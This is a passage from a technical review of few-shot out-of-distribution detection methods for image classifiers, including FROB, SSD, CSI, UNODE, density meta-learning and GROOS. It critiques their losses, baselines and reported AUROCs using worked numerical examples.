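The left-hand term is ordinary cross-entropy, and the right-hand term penalises confidence on outliers. The published formula doesn't specify which class's probability it uses, but the largest is the natural reading, since FROB scores test images by MSP. With ten classes, the penalty is 4.61 for an outlier whose top probability is 0.99 and 0.11 for one whose probabilities are all equal. The penalty's slope with respect to the top logit equals the top probability, so training corrects the most confident mistakes on outliers most strongly. The slope of PEELER's entropy loss is nearly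 zero for those outliers.

The generator $O$ turns a random vector $z$ into an image $O(z)$. Its loss has three terms, where $f_k$ is the classifier's logit for class $k$, $x$ is a known image, and $\mu$ and $\nu$ are weights:

$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j}\frac{\lVert z-z_j\rVert}{\lVert O(z)-O(z_j)\rVert}\; +\; \mu\max_{l}\frac{e^{f_l(O(z))-f_l(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(O(z))-f_k(x)}}\; +\; \nu\min_j\lVert O(z)-x_j\rVert$$

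The term on the left spreads the images out. If two random vectors are 2 apart, the ratio is 0.2 when their images are 10 apart and 4 when their images are 0.5 apart. Without this term, the generator could produce the same image every time, a failure called mode collapse, which Dionelis and colleagues find in an earlier GAN-based method.

The middle term is meant to keep the classifier's confidence low on generated images, but it does so indirectly. It compares the logits of a generated image with those of a known one, and it is smallest when the two sets differ by a constant. A copy of the known image therefore minimizes the term, however confident the classifier is about it. The term works only because the known image varies. Suppose there are ten classes, and an image that the classifier is confident about has a logit of 6 for its own class and 0 for the rest. If the classifier is confident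 that a generated image is a dog, the term is 0.10 when the known image is a dog and 0.98 when it is from any other class, an average of 0.89. If the generated image has ten equal logits, the term is 0.11 for every class of known image, so the generator does better by producing images that the classifier is unsure about.

The term on the right pulls each generated image towards its nearest training image. It measures distance in pixels, which is a poor measure of difference in content. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a dog photograph brightened by 0.1 is 5.5 away from the original but still shows a dog. The method therefore relies entirely on low classifier confidence to tell whether a generated image has left the known classes, and real but unusual dogs can also produce low confidence.

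FROB trains the generator against the classifier, then trains the classifier with the generated images added to the outliers. Dionelis and colleagues state that if the generator reaches an optimum, the classifier will too. They don't prove this, and the generator's target changes whenever the classifier does.

### Removing the generator

The main experiment uses CIFAR-10 as the known data and SVHN, the house-number photographs, as the source of training outliers. Dionelis and colleagues reduced the number of outliers step by step, with and without the generator, and tested against several datasets. The AUROCs on two of them were:

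| SVHN outliers in training | CIFAR-100, no generator | CIFAR-100, generator | SVHN, no generator | SVHN, generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,830 | 0.614 | 0.815 | 0.972 | 0.997 |
| 915 | 0.512 | 0.834 | 0.824 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.394 | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.996 |
| 0 | 0.381 | 0.865 | 0.781 | 0.895 |

Without the generator, detection of CIFAR-100 images falls to about chance level at around 800 outliers, which Dionelis and colleagues call the break point, whereas with it the AUROC stays above 0.8 for every number of outliers tested. They conclude that the generator makes performance nearly independent of the number of outliers and is the most valuable part of FROB.

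The table also shows that the real outliers do little for near-OOD detection once the generator is in place. On CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of unfamiliar animals and objects, the AUROC is highest without any SVHN house numbers. On SVHN, 80 house numbers are enough to raise the AUROC from 0.895 to 0.995. The few shots also help with artificial low-frequency noise, where the AUROC rises from 0.924 to 0.981.

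The generator does not always help. With 915 outliers and uniform noise as the test data, FROB scored 0.699 with the generator and 0.811 without it.

### A baseline that needs no outliers

The figures in the bottom row of the table are the most surprising. Without outliers or a generator, the model is an ordinary classifier scored by MSP, so its results should resemble published ones. An AUROC of 0.381 means it gives the CIFAR-100 image a higher MSP than the CIFAR-10 image in 62% of pairs, although it was trained on CIFAR-10.

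Two papers provide a check. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, the source of most of FROB's benchmark figures, include a plain classifier that Dionelis and colleagues leave out of their comparison. Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021), in *SSD*, list another. None of the detectors below used any outliers:

| Detector, CIFAR-10 as known data | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
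|---|---|---|
| FROB without its generator | 0.381 | 0.781 |
| FROB with its generator | 0.865 | 0.895 |
| Plain classifier, Bitterwolf and colleagues | 0.843 | 0.877 |
| Plain classifier, Sehwag and colleagues | 0.898 | 0.959 |

FROB with its generator falls between the two plain classifiers. The pattern is similar when SVHN is the known data. FROB without outliers reaches 0.951 on CIFAR-100 and 0.958 on CIFAR-10, while the plain classifier of Bitterwolf and colleagues reaches 0.949 and 0.952. The networks and training schedules differ, so small gaps mean nothing, but a gap of 0.46 between two plain classifiers needs an explanation. Most likely, something went wrong in training FROB's ablated version. If so, the generator appears valuable because it is compared with a broken baseline. Compared with a working one, its effect on CIFAR-100 is somewhere between slightly positive and slightly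 negative.

Other results in the paper suggest instability. For the version without a generator and with 1,830 SVHN outliers, one table gives AUROCs of 0.614 on CIFAR-100, 0.972 on SVHN and 0.984 on low-frequency noise. Another gives 0.546, 0.847 and 0.742 for what appears to be the same configuration. The paper reports no margins of error, so a reader can't tell whether the differences come from separate runs or from mistakes.

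Dionelis and colleagues also compare FROB without its generator to older methods, with all of them using 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers. They say their version outperforms the benchmarks on every measure, but with CIFAR-10 as the known data, its average AUROC was 0.860, compared with 0.962 for outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100 alone, it scored 0.760, lower than the plain classifier trained without outliers. Only the two other measures, which concern deliberate attacks, could support the claim.

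The results tables also omit accuracy on the known classes, which the paper says remains competitive. This matters because the paper presents FROB as a joint solution to classification and OOD detection.

### Guarantees against small changes

A detector that correctly rejects a photograph may accept it after changes too small to see. Bitterwolf and colleagues measure this risk in two ways. For the adversarial AUROC, an attack program searches for a slightly altered version of each outlier that makes the classifier as confident as possible. This tests only known attacks, and a better one might succeed. For the guaranteed AUROC, they calculate an upper limit on the classifier's confidence under any alteration within a fixed size, then compare known images with outliers, using each outlier's limit as its confidence.

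The calculation, interval bound propagation, passes a range of values through the network instead of a single value. For example, if a neuron multiplies two pixels by 2 and −3 and adds the results, pixel values of 0.50 and 0.20 give an output of 0.40. If each pixel may change by 0.01, the output can reach at most $2\times0.51-3\times0.19=0.45$ and at least 0.35. Each layer passes its ranges to the next, and the final ranges limit the confidence. The ranges usually become wider than necessary along the way, so a low guaranteed AUROC means that the calculation can't rule out an attack, not that one exists.

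GOOD, the method of Bitterwolf and colleagues, trains the classifier to keep this limit low on outliers. Every method they tested without such training, including outlier exposure, had a guaranteed AUROC of zero on the three photographic test sets for CIFAR-10. FROB's published loss does not include the limit either, yet some of FROB's guaranteed AUROCs exceed 0.9. Its training code presumably includes a limit like GOOD's that the published formula omits.

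Even so, FROB's guarantees are weak on outliers unlike the real ones used in training, where they matter most. With the generator and 80 SVHN outliers, its guaranteed AUROC was 0.928 on SVHN, but only 0.07 on CIFAR-100 and 0.02 on uniform noise. Without the real outliers, it was close to zero on every test set. The generator therefore provides almost no certified protection, although the paper describes its images as strong adversarial samples.

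Adding 73,257 images from 80 Million Tiny Images raised the figure on CIFAR-100 to 0.43 but lowered the ordinary AUROC from 0.837 to 0.772. With that many added images, the setting is hardly few-shot. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because a second table gives 0.345 for the same nominal setting. The two tables differ more on uniform noise, with values of 0.788 and 0.179.

FROB's adversarial results are even harder to interpret. In every row of every table, its adversarial AUROC equals its ordinary AUROC to three decimal places, even where the guaranteed AUROC is zero. An effective attack should raise the classifier's confidence on at least some outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that attacks on OOD detectors often get stuck where the classifier's output is flat and gives no direction to follow, so they needed several restarts and attacks transferred from other models.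 FROB's identical figures are more likely due to a failed attack than to a detector that no attack can affect.

The benchmark for GOOD also needs correcting, because Dionelis and colleagues use the version that applies the guarantee to all training outliers, which has an AUROC of only 0.700 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, Bitterwolf and colleagues prefer a version that applies the guarantee to the easiest 80% of them. Its ordinary AUROC is 0.856 and its guaranteed AUROC is 0.423, compared with 0.760 and 0.560 for FROB without its generator. Bitterwolf and colleagues' follow-up, *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021), claims guarantees with almost no loss in ordinary detection.

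### One known class and 80 anomalies

Dionelis and colleagues also treat each CIFAR-10 class in turn as the only known one, with 80 images from the other nine classes as outliers. FROB's mean AUROC was 0.784, and adding SVHN as another source of outliers raised it to 0.802. The best competing method in their table scored 0.756.

That method comes from Sheynin, Benaim and Wolf (2021), in *A Hierarchical Transformation-Discriminating Generative Model for Few Shot Anomaly Detection*. It models small patches of each training image at several scales and judges a new image by how reliably a discriminator can tell which transformation was applied to its patches. Its few shots are the normal images it trains on, whereas FROB's 80 shots are anomalies from the same classes it later has to reject.

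The figures for individual classes don't show a clear winner anyway. FROB did better on five classes and worse on the other five, including cars, ships and trucks. (The ten published figures for the method of Sheynin and colleagues average 0.740, not 0.756.)

FROB is also tested with a single class, but its formulas rely on a softmax and so fail in that case, just as PEELER does. The penalty on outliers becomes infinite. The test must have used something else, perhaps an extra output for anomalies, but the paper does not give a one-class version of either loss.

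Dionelis's *FROB* (2022), the conference version, makes a more cautious main claim than the preprint. Its abstract claims "competitive performance" rather than "competitive state-of-the-art performance", along with better robustness to the number and variety of outliers. The ablation is the main support for the robustness claim, so the doubt about its baseline also applies to the published version unless the experiments changed.

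### A few real outliers without a generator: SSD

SSD can use a few known outliers to detect others. It generates none, although Dionelis and colleagues describe it as a method that creates OOD samples. Sehwag and colleagues first train an encoder on unlabelled known images by contrastive learning. The encoder receives two randomly altered copies of each image and learns to place them close together and far from copies of other images. A query's score is the Mahalanobis distance between its feature and the average feature of the known images.

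If examples of the expected outliers are available, SSD subtracts a second distance. With $h$ for the query's features, and a mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ for each group,

$$s(x)=(h-\mu_{\text{in}})^\top\Sigma_{\text{in}}^{-1}(h-\mu_{\text{in}})-(h-\mu_{\text{out}})^\top\Sigma_{\text{out}}^{-1}(h-\mu_{\text{out}})$$

SSD gives a query a high score and rejects it if the query is far from the known images and close to the outliers. Suppose two queries are both at a squared distance of 30 from the known images. If one is at 12 from the outliers and the other at 40, their scores are 30 − 12 = 18 and 30 − 40 = −10. The outliers therefore let SSD separate two queries that it could not separate by their distance to the known images alone.

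Sehwag and colleagues use one or five images from each class of the test outlier dataset, so the amount of data depends on the number of classes. Five-shot detection uses 50 images when the outliers are from CIFAR-10 and 500 when they are from CIFAR-100. Even 500 images are too few to estimate a covariance matrix over thousands of features, which is why the Mahalanobis detector failed in the HyperMix tests. To address this, their method, SSD, makes about ten altered copies of each outlier and uses a shrinkage estimator, which pulls the estimated matrix towards a simpler and more stable one.

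With CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, five images per class raised the AUROC from 0.696 to 0.783. Shrinkage alone raised it to 0.771, and the extra copies added the rest. The gain was larger on ImageNet-O, a set of images that ImageNet classifiers tend to mistake for known classes, where the AUROC rose from 0.452 to 0.894 with one image per class and 0.933 with five. But with STL-10, another set of small photographs, as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, five images per class lowered the AUROC from 0.948 to 0.900, so a rough model of the outliers can evidently be worse than none when the detector already works well.

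These gains come from an easier test than the one used for outlier exposure, because the sample outliers come from the same dataset as the test outliers. SSD is useful for someone who knows which outliers to expect, such as a factory that has seen five examples of each common defect. The FROB experiments suggest that sample outliers help less when the expectation is wrong, since house numbers improved the rejection of other house numbers but not of CIFAR-100 images.

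### Rotated copies as outliers: CSI

Transformations can provide outliers without a generator or a collection. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) starts from the same kind of contrastive learning as SSD. Ordinary contrastive learning avoids some transformations, such as rotation, because treating an image and its rotated copy as the same can make the features worse. CSI uses those transformations but pushes the altered copy away from the original. It also trains the network to predict which transformation an image has undergone.

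In an ordinary photograph, gravity and the photographer's habits determine which way up things are. To detect that a horse is upside down, a network has to learn where the legs, head and back belong, and the features it learns can also help it detect that something is not a horse.

CSI's basic score is a query's cosine similarity to the nearest training image multiplied by the length of the query's feature vector, which tends to be greater for known images. The full score repeats this for each transformation, comparing the rotated query with rotated training images, and adds the output of the transformation classifier. Dionelis and colleagues point out that this takes more computation at test time than reading an MSP.

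On one-class CIFAR-10, CSI trained on a whole class of images with no anomalies and reached a mean AUROC of 0.943, compared with 0.901 for the best earlier method and 0.900 for SSD. FROB's 0.784 with 80 anomalies looks poor by comparison, particularly if it also had a whole class to train on, as its other experiments suggest. The amount of normal data makes a large difference in this test. An older method based on geometric transformations scores 0.735 in FROB's table and 0.860 in Tack and colleagues' table.

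Tack and colleagues want transformations that produce outliers near the known images but not too near. To choose one, they train an ordinary contrastive model and measure how well it separates the original images from transformed ones. They call the resulting AUROC "OOD-ness" and report that transformations with a high value make better outliers. A value near 0.5 means the transformed images still look like known ones.

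### When an outlier is still a known example

*Universal Novelty Detection Through Adaptive Contrastive Learning* (Mirzaei, Nafez et al., 2024) gives the example of rotating a car and a bottle. A photograph of an upside-down car is unlike nearly all photographs of cars, so it can serve as an outlier. A rotated bottle is still a valid bottle, because bottles can lie on their sides or point in any direction, and from above a bottle is a circle that looks the same at every angle. Training the network to push the rotated bottle away teaches it to reject images it should accept.

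House numbers have the same problem. A 0 turned upside down is still a 0, and a 6 becomes a 9, which is an outlier only if 9 is not among the known classes. Mirzaei and colleagues report that one existing detector reached 98% AUROC on CIFAR-10 but only 65% on SVHN. They attribute such failures to assumptions that suit one dataset but not another.

UNODE chooses the transformations for each dataset automatically. A pretrained network extracts features from the original images and from copies altered by each candidate transformation. For each transformation, UNODE estimates how much the two feature distributions differ, and a softmax converts these differences into selection probabilities. For every batch, UNODE draws a random number of transformations according to these probabilities and applies them one after another.

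Suppose the candidates for bottles are rotation, with a difference of 0.2, and two harsher distortions, with differences of 1.5 and 2.0. Rotation gets a probability of 9%. If UNODE applies one, two or three transformations equally often, about 3% of the outliers will be bottles that it has only rotated. If a detector always used rotation, all its outliers would be false ones like these. The softmax never gives a transformation a probability of zero, so UNODE produces fewer false outliers but doesn't eliminate them.

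UNODE's estimate of the differences is less convincing than the idea behind it. The method reduces the features to one dimension with t-SNE, a visualisation technique that preserves neighbourhoods but not a common scale, and the published formula compares the coordinates directly instead of their densities. CSI's separation test would be a simpler way to do this. For bottles it should give a value near 0.5, a sign that rotation should not be used. Mirzaei and colleagues nevertheless report that UNODE improved average AUROC across their benchmarks by 7% and halved the variance between them.

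Collected outliers can be false too. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from 80 Million Tiny Images but still found pictures of CIFAR-10 classes among the rest. GOOD's strict version had to keep confidence low around every one of these, which it could do only by lowering confidence on known images as well. Its AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell to 0.700, compared with 0.843 for the plain classifier. Exempting the hardest 20% of outliers in each batch from the guarantee raised it to 0.856. FROB could use a similar filter on its generated images, but the filter would exclude those that most resemble known classes, which are the ones its generator is meant to produce.

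### How near is near enough?

Mirzaei and colleagues give a theoretical argument for outliers that lie close to the known data. They model the known images, the training outliers and the real outliers as three normal distributions with the same spread. Put the known images at 0 on a line and the real outliers at 4, with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that learns from the training outliers places its boundary halfway between them and the known images:

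| Position of training outliers | Boundary | Known images rejected | Real outliers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 31% | under 0.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 2% | 2% |
| 6 | 3 | 0.1% | 16% |
| 8 | 4 | under 0.1% | 50% |

When training outliers lie far from the known images, the classifier can accept real outliers that fall in between. This is more likely if the real outliers shift towards the known images, for example because of noise or a deliberate attack. After a shift of 1, a classifier trained with outliers at 6 accepts half of the real ones.

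The formal argument covers only training outliers that are at least as far away as the real ones. It leaves out the case in the table's top row, where the training outliers are closer, and FROB is exposed to that case. Its generator is rewarded for getting as close as possible to the training images, and its loss has no term for how close the real outliers will be. *ARES*, the 2025 synthesis method that moves its outliers out of the known region, makes the top-row case less likely but risks the cases in the bottom two rows.

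Using transformed copies as outliers may also hurt performance on the known classes, because the detector learns to treat alterations that a user's own photographs may contain as signs of an outlier. This could add to the loss of accuracy on altered images that Li and colleagues found after outlier exposure. Methods for CLIP, a model that connects images with text, use crops of the known images as outliers and run a similar risk when a crop still contains part of the object.

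## Describing only the known classes: density models and generic representations

A detector can also describe only the known classes. It finds where the support images lie in the embedding space and rejects any query that falls elsewhere, so nobody has to decide how close training outliers should be to the known classes. It is hard to tell from five examples how far a class extends, so the network must learn this from other classes beforehand. Some of these methods use outliers in that earlier training, so the claim that they need none is true only of adaptation to a user's task.

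### A density fitted in one step

Iwata and Kumagai (2022), in *Meta-Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Density Estimation in Latent Space*, describe each known class by a normal distribution. If $f$ is the embedding, the density of a query $x$ in a task with $N$ classes is

$$p(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{N} w_k\,\mathcal{N}\big(f(x);\,\mu_k,\Sigma_k\big)$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre of class $k$, $\Sigma_k$ its covariance matrix and $w_k$ its weight. The outlier score is $u(x)=-\log p(x)$, so the detector rejects queries in regions of low density.

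Adaptation takes no gradient steps, because the best-fitting parameters have a formula. For a class with $K$ support images $x_1,\dots,x_K$,

$$\mu_k=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}f(x_i),\qquad \Sigma_k=\frac{1}{K}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{K}(f(x_i)-\mu_k)(f(x_i)-\mu_k)^\top+\beta I\Big)$$

The term $\beta I$ adds a variance of $\beta/K$ in every direction. Without it, the matrix would have no inverse, as in the HyperMix tests of Mahalanobis distance. Here, however, meta-training adjusts both $\beta$ and the embedding to make the fitted density useful.

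The printed formula for the weight, $w_k = 1/K$, does no harm when every class has the same number of images. But with ten images of lions and five of vases, it would give lions half the weight of vases, whereas maximum likelihood would give lions twice the weight of vases.

A density avoids the flaw of the softmax because it is low when a query is far from every known class. If all classes have the same spherical covariance, as prototypical networks assume, the MSP is the largest term in the sum above divided by the whole sum. That sum is the density, so the division removes this information. Iwata and Kumagai describe the MSP as proportional to the largest term, overlooking that the divisor changes with each query.

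### Three support points on a line

Suppose the embedding has one dimension, the only known class has support points at 1, 2 and 3, and $\beta$ is 1. The centre is 2 and the variance is $(1+0+1+1)/3=1$. A known query at 2.5 has an outlier score of 1.04, and an unknown one at 5 scores 5.42.

If the three support images had been at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, the variance without $\beta$ would be 0.0067, and the known query at 2.5 would be six standard deviations from the centre. With $\beta$ the variance is 0.34, and the query is less than one standard deviation away. The regularisation keeps the estimated variance for lions from being too small when the five photographs of them are alike.

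With a single class on a line, $\beta$ changes the scores but not their order. The order can change when classes have different spreads. For example, if one class is centred at 0 with a variance of 4 and another at 10 with a variance of 0.25, queries at 2 and 8 are each 2 away from the nearer centre. The query at 2 scores 2.8 and the query at 8 scores 8.7, because a distance of 2 is one standard deviation in the first class and four in the second. If both classes shared a covariance, the two queries would have the same score.

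### Outliers in the outer loop

In each meta-training episode, Iwata and Kumagai fit the density to known support images alone, then test it on known queries $Q_{\text{in}}$ and outliers $Q_{\text{out}}$ from other meta-training tasks. The network maximises

$$\frac{1}{|Q_{\text{in}}|\,|Q_{\text{out}}|}\sum_{x\in Q_{\text{in}}}\;\sum_{x'\in Q_{\text{out}}}\sigma\big(u(x')-u(x)\big)$$

averaged over episodes. This is a smooth version of the AUROC, with a sigmoid in place of a count of correctly ordered pairs. The method therefore needs outliers for meta-training, and only the adaptation step does without them.

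In the example on the line, the known query at 2.5 and the unknown one at 5 contribute 0.99 to the objective, so training can gain little more from them. An unknown query at 3 has a score of 1.42, and its pair with the same known query contributes 0.59. The slope of the sigmoid is 0.01 for the distant outlier and 0.24 for the near one, so pairs with nearly equal scores affect training most. The worst mistakes also have little effect. If a known query lies at 6 and an unknown one at 3, the slope is only 0.0006. PEELER's entropy loss has the same weakness.

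The objective compares scores only within an episode, so a threshold chosen on the base classes may fail on new ones, as OOD-MAML's did.

### What the density adds and what the outliers add

Iwata and Kumagai tested tasks with five known classes, five support examples of each and one unknown class. Two of their six datasets contain text, namely Japanese patents and web pages represented by word counts. For the CIFAR-10 and SVHN tests, they meta-trained on MiniImageNet and used one of the two datasets as known and the other as unknown. The AUROCs below include a version of their method trained only to classify, which sees no outliers at any stage:

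| Method | Omniglot | MiniImageNet | CIFAR-10 known | SVHN known | Patents | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network with MSP, no outliers | 0.888 | 0.577 | 0.565 | 0.369 | 0.737 | 0.705 |
| Density, no outliers | 0.990 | 0.621 | 0.471 | 0.989 | 0.824 | 0.785 |
| Density, outliers in meta-training | 0.992 | 0.673 | 0.619 | 0.989 | 0.873 | 0.828 |
| Shared covariance, outliers in meta-training | 0.989 | 0.520 | 0.623 | 0.988 | 0.875 | 0.826 |
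| Single normal distribution, outliers in meta-training | 0.989 | 0.539 | 0.626 | 0.984 | 0.878 | 0.828 |
| OOD-MAML | 0.982 | 0.672 | 0.669 | 0.656 | 0.810 | 0.767 |

Without any outliers, the density beats MSP in five of the six tests. Adding outliers to meta-training raises the AUROC by four to fifteen points in four tests and hardly changes it in the other two, where it is already about 0.99. On the two text datasets, switching from MSP to a density raises the AUROC nearly twice as much as adding outliers does. However, the outliers lower classification accuracy on MiniImageNet from 60.2% to 55.5%. Iwata and Kumagai suggest adding a classification term to the loss for users who want both detection and classification.

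The model's distinctive feature, a separate covariance for each class, made a large difference only on MiniImageNet. On the other datasets, a shared covariance did about as well, as did a single normal distribution that ignores the class labels. Even the MiniImageNet result is doubtful, because the shared-covariance model classified only 31.9% of queries correctly there, which suggests its training failed.

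Other baselines are broken. MAML scored with ODIN had an AUROC of 0.003 on web pages, although a detector that gave every query the same score should get 0.5. The published AUROC formula may be the cause, because it counts a tie as a full error instead of half an error, so a saturated softmax that returned 1 for every query would get an AUROC of zero. LCBO, the learned class boundary from Wang's group, reached only 0.559 on Omniglot, compared with 0.991 in *One Representation to Rule Them All*, which also used a four-layer network. The comparison also omits the obvious baseline, minimum distance to a class prototype.

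OOD-MAML is a stronger baseline. It tied with the density method on MiniImageNet and was ahead with CIFAR-10 as the known data, although Iwata and Kumagai say it did worse. Its score of 0.672 on MiniImageNet is also close to the 0.67 implied by Jeong and Kim's published rates. However, the density method was faster to meta-train, taking 4.6 hours on Omniglot compared with 13.2 for OOD-MAML.

### Why house numbers look familiar

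The same density method reached 0.989 when house numbers were known and photographs were unknown, but 0.619 when the two were swapped. Iwata and Kumagai cite an earlier finding that density models trained on CIFAR-10 often assign SVHN images a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images.

Differences in spread can produce this pattern. Suppose photographs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 on some feature, and house numbers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A density fitted to house numbers is narrow, so most photographs fall outside it and the AUROC is about 0.90. A density fitted to photographs is broad, and house numbers lie near its centre, where the density is highest. The AUROC is then about 0.26, even with a perfect fit. A high density therefore doesn't show that a query belongs to the known classes, although a low one can show that it is unusual for them. Fixing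 this requires an embedding that moves unknown images out of the region that known ones occupy.

A prototypical network scored with ODIN failed differently. Its AUROC was 0.799 with CIFAR-10 known and 0.199 with SVHN known, so it usually gave CIFAR-10 images higher in-distribution scores than SVHN images, whichever dataset the support set came from. Iwata and Kumagai attribute this to its meta-training on MiniImageNet, which, like CIFAR-10, consists of photographs.

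### A point that stands for anything

GROOS, the method proposed in *One Representation to Rule Them All*, adds one point to a prototypical network. This point, called the generic representation, stands for the data as a whole rather than any one class and is placed at the origin of the embedding space. (Frikha and colleagues used the origin in the same way for tasks with one known class.) An extra linear layer at the end of the encoder helps the network arrange the classes around the point.

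If $d_0$ is a query's distance to the generic point and $d_k$ its distance to prototype $k$, the outlier score is

$$s(x)=\frac{e^{-d_0}}{e^{-d_0}+\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{-d_k}}$$

A query that lies 2 from its own prototype, 6 from the generic point and 8 from the other four prototypes scores 0.02. A query that lies 2 from the generic point and 6 from all five prototypes scores 0.92. The detector rejects scores above a threshold. (The paper's text reverses this rule in one place, but its algorithm has it right.)

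The generic point only partly fixes the problem with the softmax. If the known query in this example moves 20 units away at right angles to all the points, its distances become 20.1, 20.9 and 21.5, and its score rises only to 0.19. The detector would still accept it at a threshold of 0.5, even though its minimum distance has increased tenfold. GROOS can detect a query that lies between the classes more easily than one that lies far from all of them.

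GROOS meta-trains its encoder on episodes that include outliers (out-of-support examples), and the paper reports that no extra loss term was necessary. This is probably because the softmax already has an output for "unknown", so ordinary cross-entropy can use the outliers directly.

### The condition on the classes

For GROOS to work in every episode, each image must be closest to its own class and next closest to the generic point. With $g$ as the generic point, an image $x$ of class $c$ must satisfy

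$$\lVert f(x)-\mu_c\rVert<\lVert f(x)-g\rVert<\lVert f(x)-\mu_{c'}\rVert\quad\text{for every other class } c'$$

The left-hand inequality lets the detector accept the image when class $c$ is in the support set. The right-hand inequality lets the detector reject the image when $c$ is absent, instead of assigning it to a neighbouring class.

Some arrangements make this impossible. For example, the generic point could be at 1 on a line, with one class at 0 and another at −1. An image of the class at −1 would then have to be both left of 0, to be closer to its own prototype than to the generic point, and right of 0.5, to be closer to the generic point than to the other class. One arrangement that works has the generic point in the middle and four classes at equal distances to its north, south, east and west. The paper proves that each class's permitted region must border the region closest to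 the generic point, so the classes are arranged around that point.

This condition is hard to meet for similar classes. If all images sat on their prototypes, at equal distances from the generic point, any two classes would have to be more than 60 degrees apart when viewed from that point. A space of several hundred dimensions has room for far more such classes than any of these datasets contains. Training can therefore separate the base classes, but nothing forces two similar novel classes apart. Two dog breeds that the network was never trained to distinguish may well lie closer to each other than to the generic point.

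### Why the paper prefers "out-of-support"

Wang's group had called unknown queries "out-of-episode". *One Representation to Rule Them All* objects to this term because the queries are in the episode's query set, and only their classes are missing from the support set. It also avoids "out-of-distribution" because an unknown query may differ from the known ones only in its class, like the other breeds in the example of Newfoundlands and pugs. Standard OOD tests at the time used much cruder differences, such as random noise or handwritten digits among CIFAR-10 photographs.

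The new term also has limits. By the paper's definition, an out-of-support image must come from the same data distribution as the labelled examples, so a house number among animal photographs doesn't count, although a detector should reject it too. In probability, "support" already means the set of values that a distribution can produce, and the paper also uses the word in that sense when it mentions classes that have "support in a data distribution".

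### Far from the training data

When the base and novel classes came from one dataset, GROOS had a small lead with a ResNet18 encoder. Its AUROC was 0.902 on CIFAR-100 and 0.906 on CUB-200, less than two points above minimum distance. But with a four-layer encoder, its AUROC on CUB-200 was 0.666, five points below LCBO's.

A harder experiment trained every method on part of ImageNet and tested it on other datasets without further training. For this situation the paper proposes Centred GROOS, which moves the generic point to the average embedding of all support images and queries in the task. The origin is a sensible centre only for data that the network has learned to arrange around it. The AUROCs in 5-way 5-shot tasks were:

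| Test dataset | Minimum distance | LCBO | GROOS | Centred GROOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held-out classes | 0.950 | 0.926 | 0.957 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.801 | 0.763 | 0.743 | 0.806 |
| Omniglot | 0.855 | 0.685 | 0.746 | 0.821 |
| Aircraft | 0.594 | 0.547 | 0.538 | 0.618 |
| Textures | 0.727 | 0.653 | 0.752 | 0.823 |
| Fruits | 0.953 | 0.890 | 0.912 | 0.962 |

Averaged over the five datasets other than ImageNet, Centred GROOS scores 0.806, minimum distance 0.786, GROOS 0.738 and LCBO 0.708. When the data change, scores fall most for the methods that learn more from the base classes. Centred GROOS scores highest on four of the five datasets, but its lead is large only on textures. On aircraft, its lead of 0.024 is smaller than its published margin of error of 0.047.

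All four methods are close to useless on aircraft. Aircraft models differ in details such as the shape of an engine or the number of windows, and training on ImageNet rarely requires an encoder to distinguish such details. A larger encoder, ResNet50, did not help. The paper concludes that considerable work remains before few-shot models can satisfactorily detect unknown examples in data that differ greatly from their training data.

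Centring relies on the batch containing many unknown queries. Half of the queries in these tests were unknown, which pulled the average of the queries away from the known classes. If nearly all of a user's queries were known, the average would lie in the middle of the known classes, and in a task with a single class it would nearly coincide with that class's prototype. The detector could then no longer tell the class from the generic point. A query's score under centred GROOS also depends on the other queries in its batch, so the same query would be scored differently on its own.

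### A classifier that never trains on outliers

The method in *Bayesian Few-Shot Classification with One-vs-Each Pólya-Gamma Augmented Gaussian Processes* uses no outliers in either phase. It is trained only to classify, and its test on unknown queries is a by-product. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. This one gives every logit a mean of zero before it has any data, and each support image then changes the logits of images similar to it. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two images' embeddings, multiplied by a learned scale.

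An ordinary softmax makes the exact calculation intractable, so the method replaces it with a product of pairwise comparisons. If $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, the likelihood of that class is

$$\prod_{j\neq i}\sigma(z_i-z_j)$$

With logits of 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0, this gives 0.60 for the first class, slightly below the softmax's 0.65. The Pólya-Gamma variables in the title are auxiliary random numbers that turn each step of the calculation into a draw from a normal distribution. Meta-training adjusts the encoder to maximize the probability of the known images' labels.

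The largest logit can reveal an outlier because a query unlike every support image keeps logits close to their starting value of zero, which prototypical networks do not ensure. The equations imply that a query's expected logits add up to zero, since all classes share the same prior and only differences between logits affect the likelihood. A clear image of a lion might have a logit of 2.0 for "lion" and −0.5 for each of the other four classes, while an unfamiliar image might have 0.2 for one class and −0.05 for each of the others.

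A query that fits two known classes equally well might have logits of 0.75, 0.75, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Its largest logit is well below the lion's, even though the query is familiar. Like MSP, the score is therefore weak on ambiguous queries. It is hard to say how much this matters in practice, because the paper presents its detection results only as a chart.

### Hundreds of images instead of five

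Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, also train without outliers. Their training sets have between 500 and 5,000 images in ten classes, or at least 50 per class, which is small only by the standards of ordinary deep learning. The network trains on these classes directly, without episodes.

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single set of weights. Raina and Schmah draw 500 sets from this distribution and average the logits they produce for each image. Suppose two sets give a known digit a top logit of 6 and 5, and give an unknown image 7 and −3 for the same class. The first set alone would rank the unknown image as more familiar, but the averages are 5.5 for the known digit and 2 for the unknown image. Averaging helps when the sets produce similar logits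 for known images and different logits for unknown ones.

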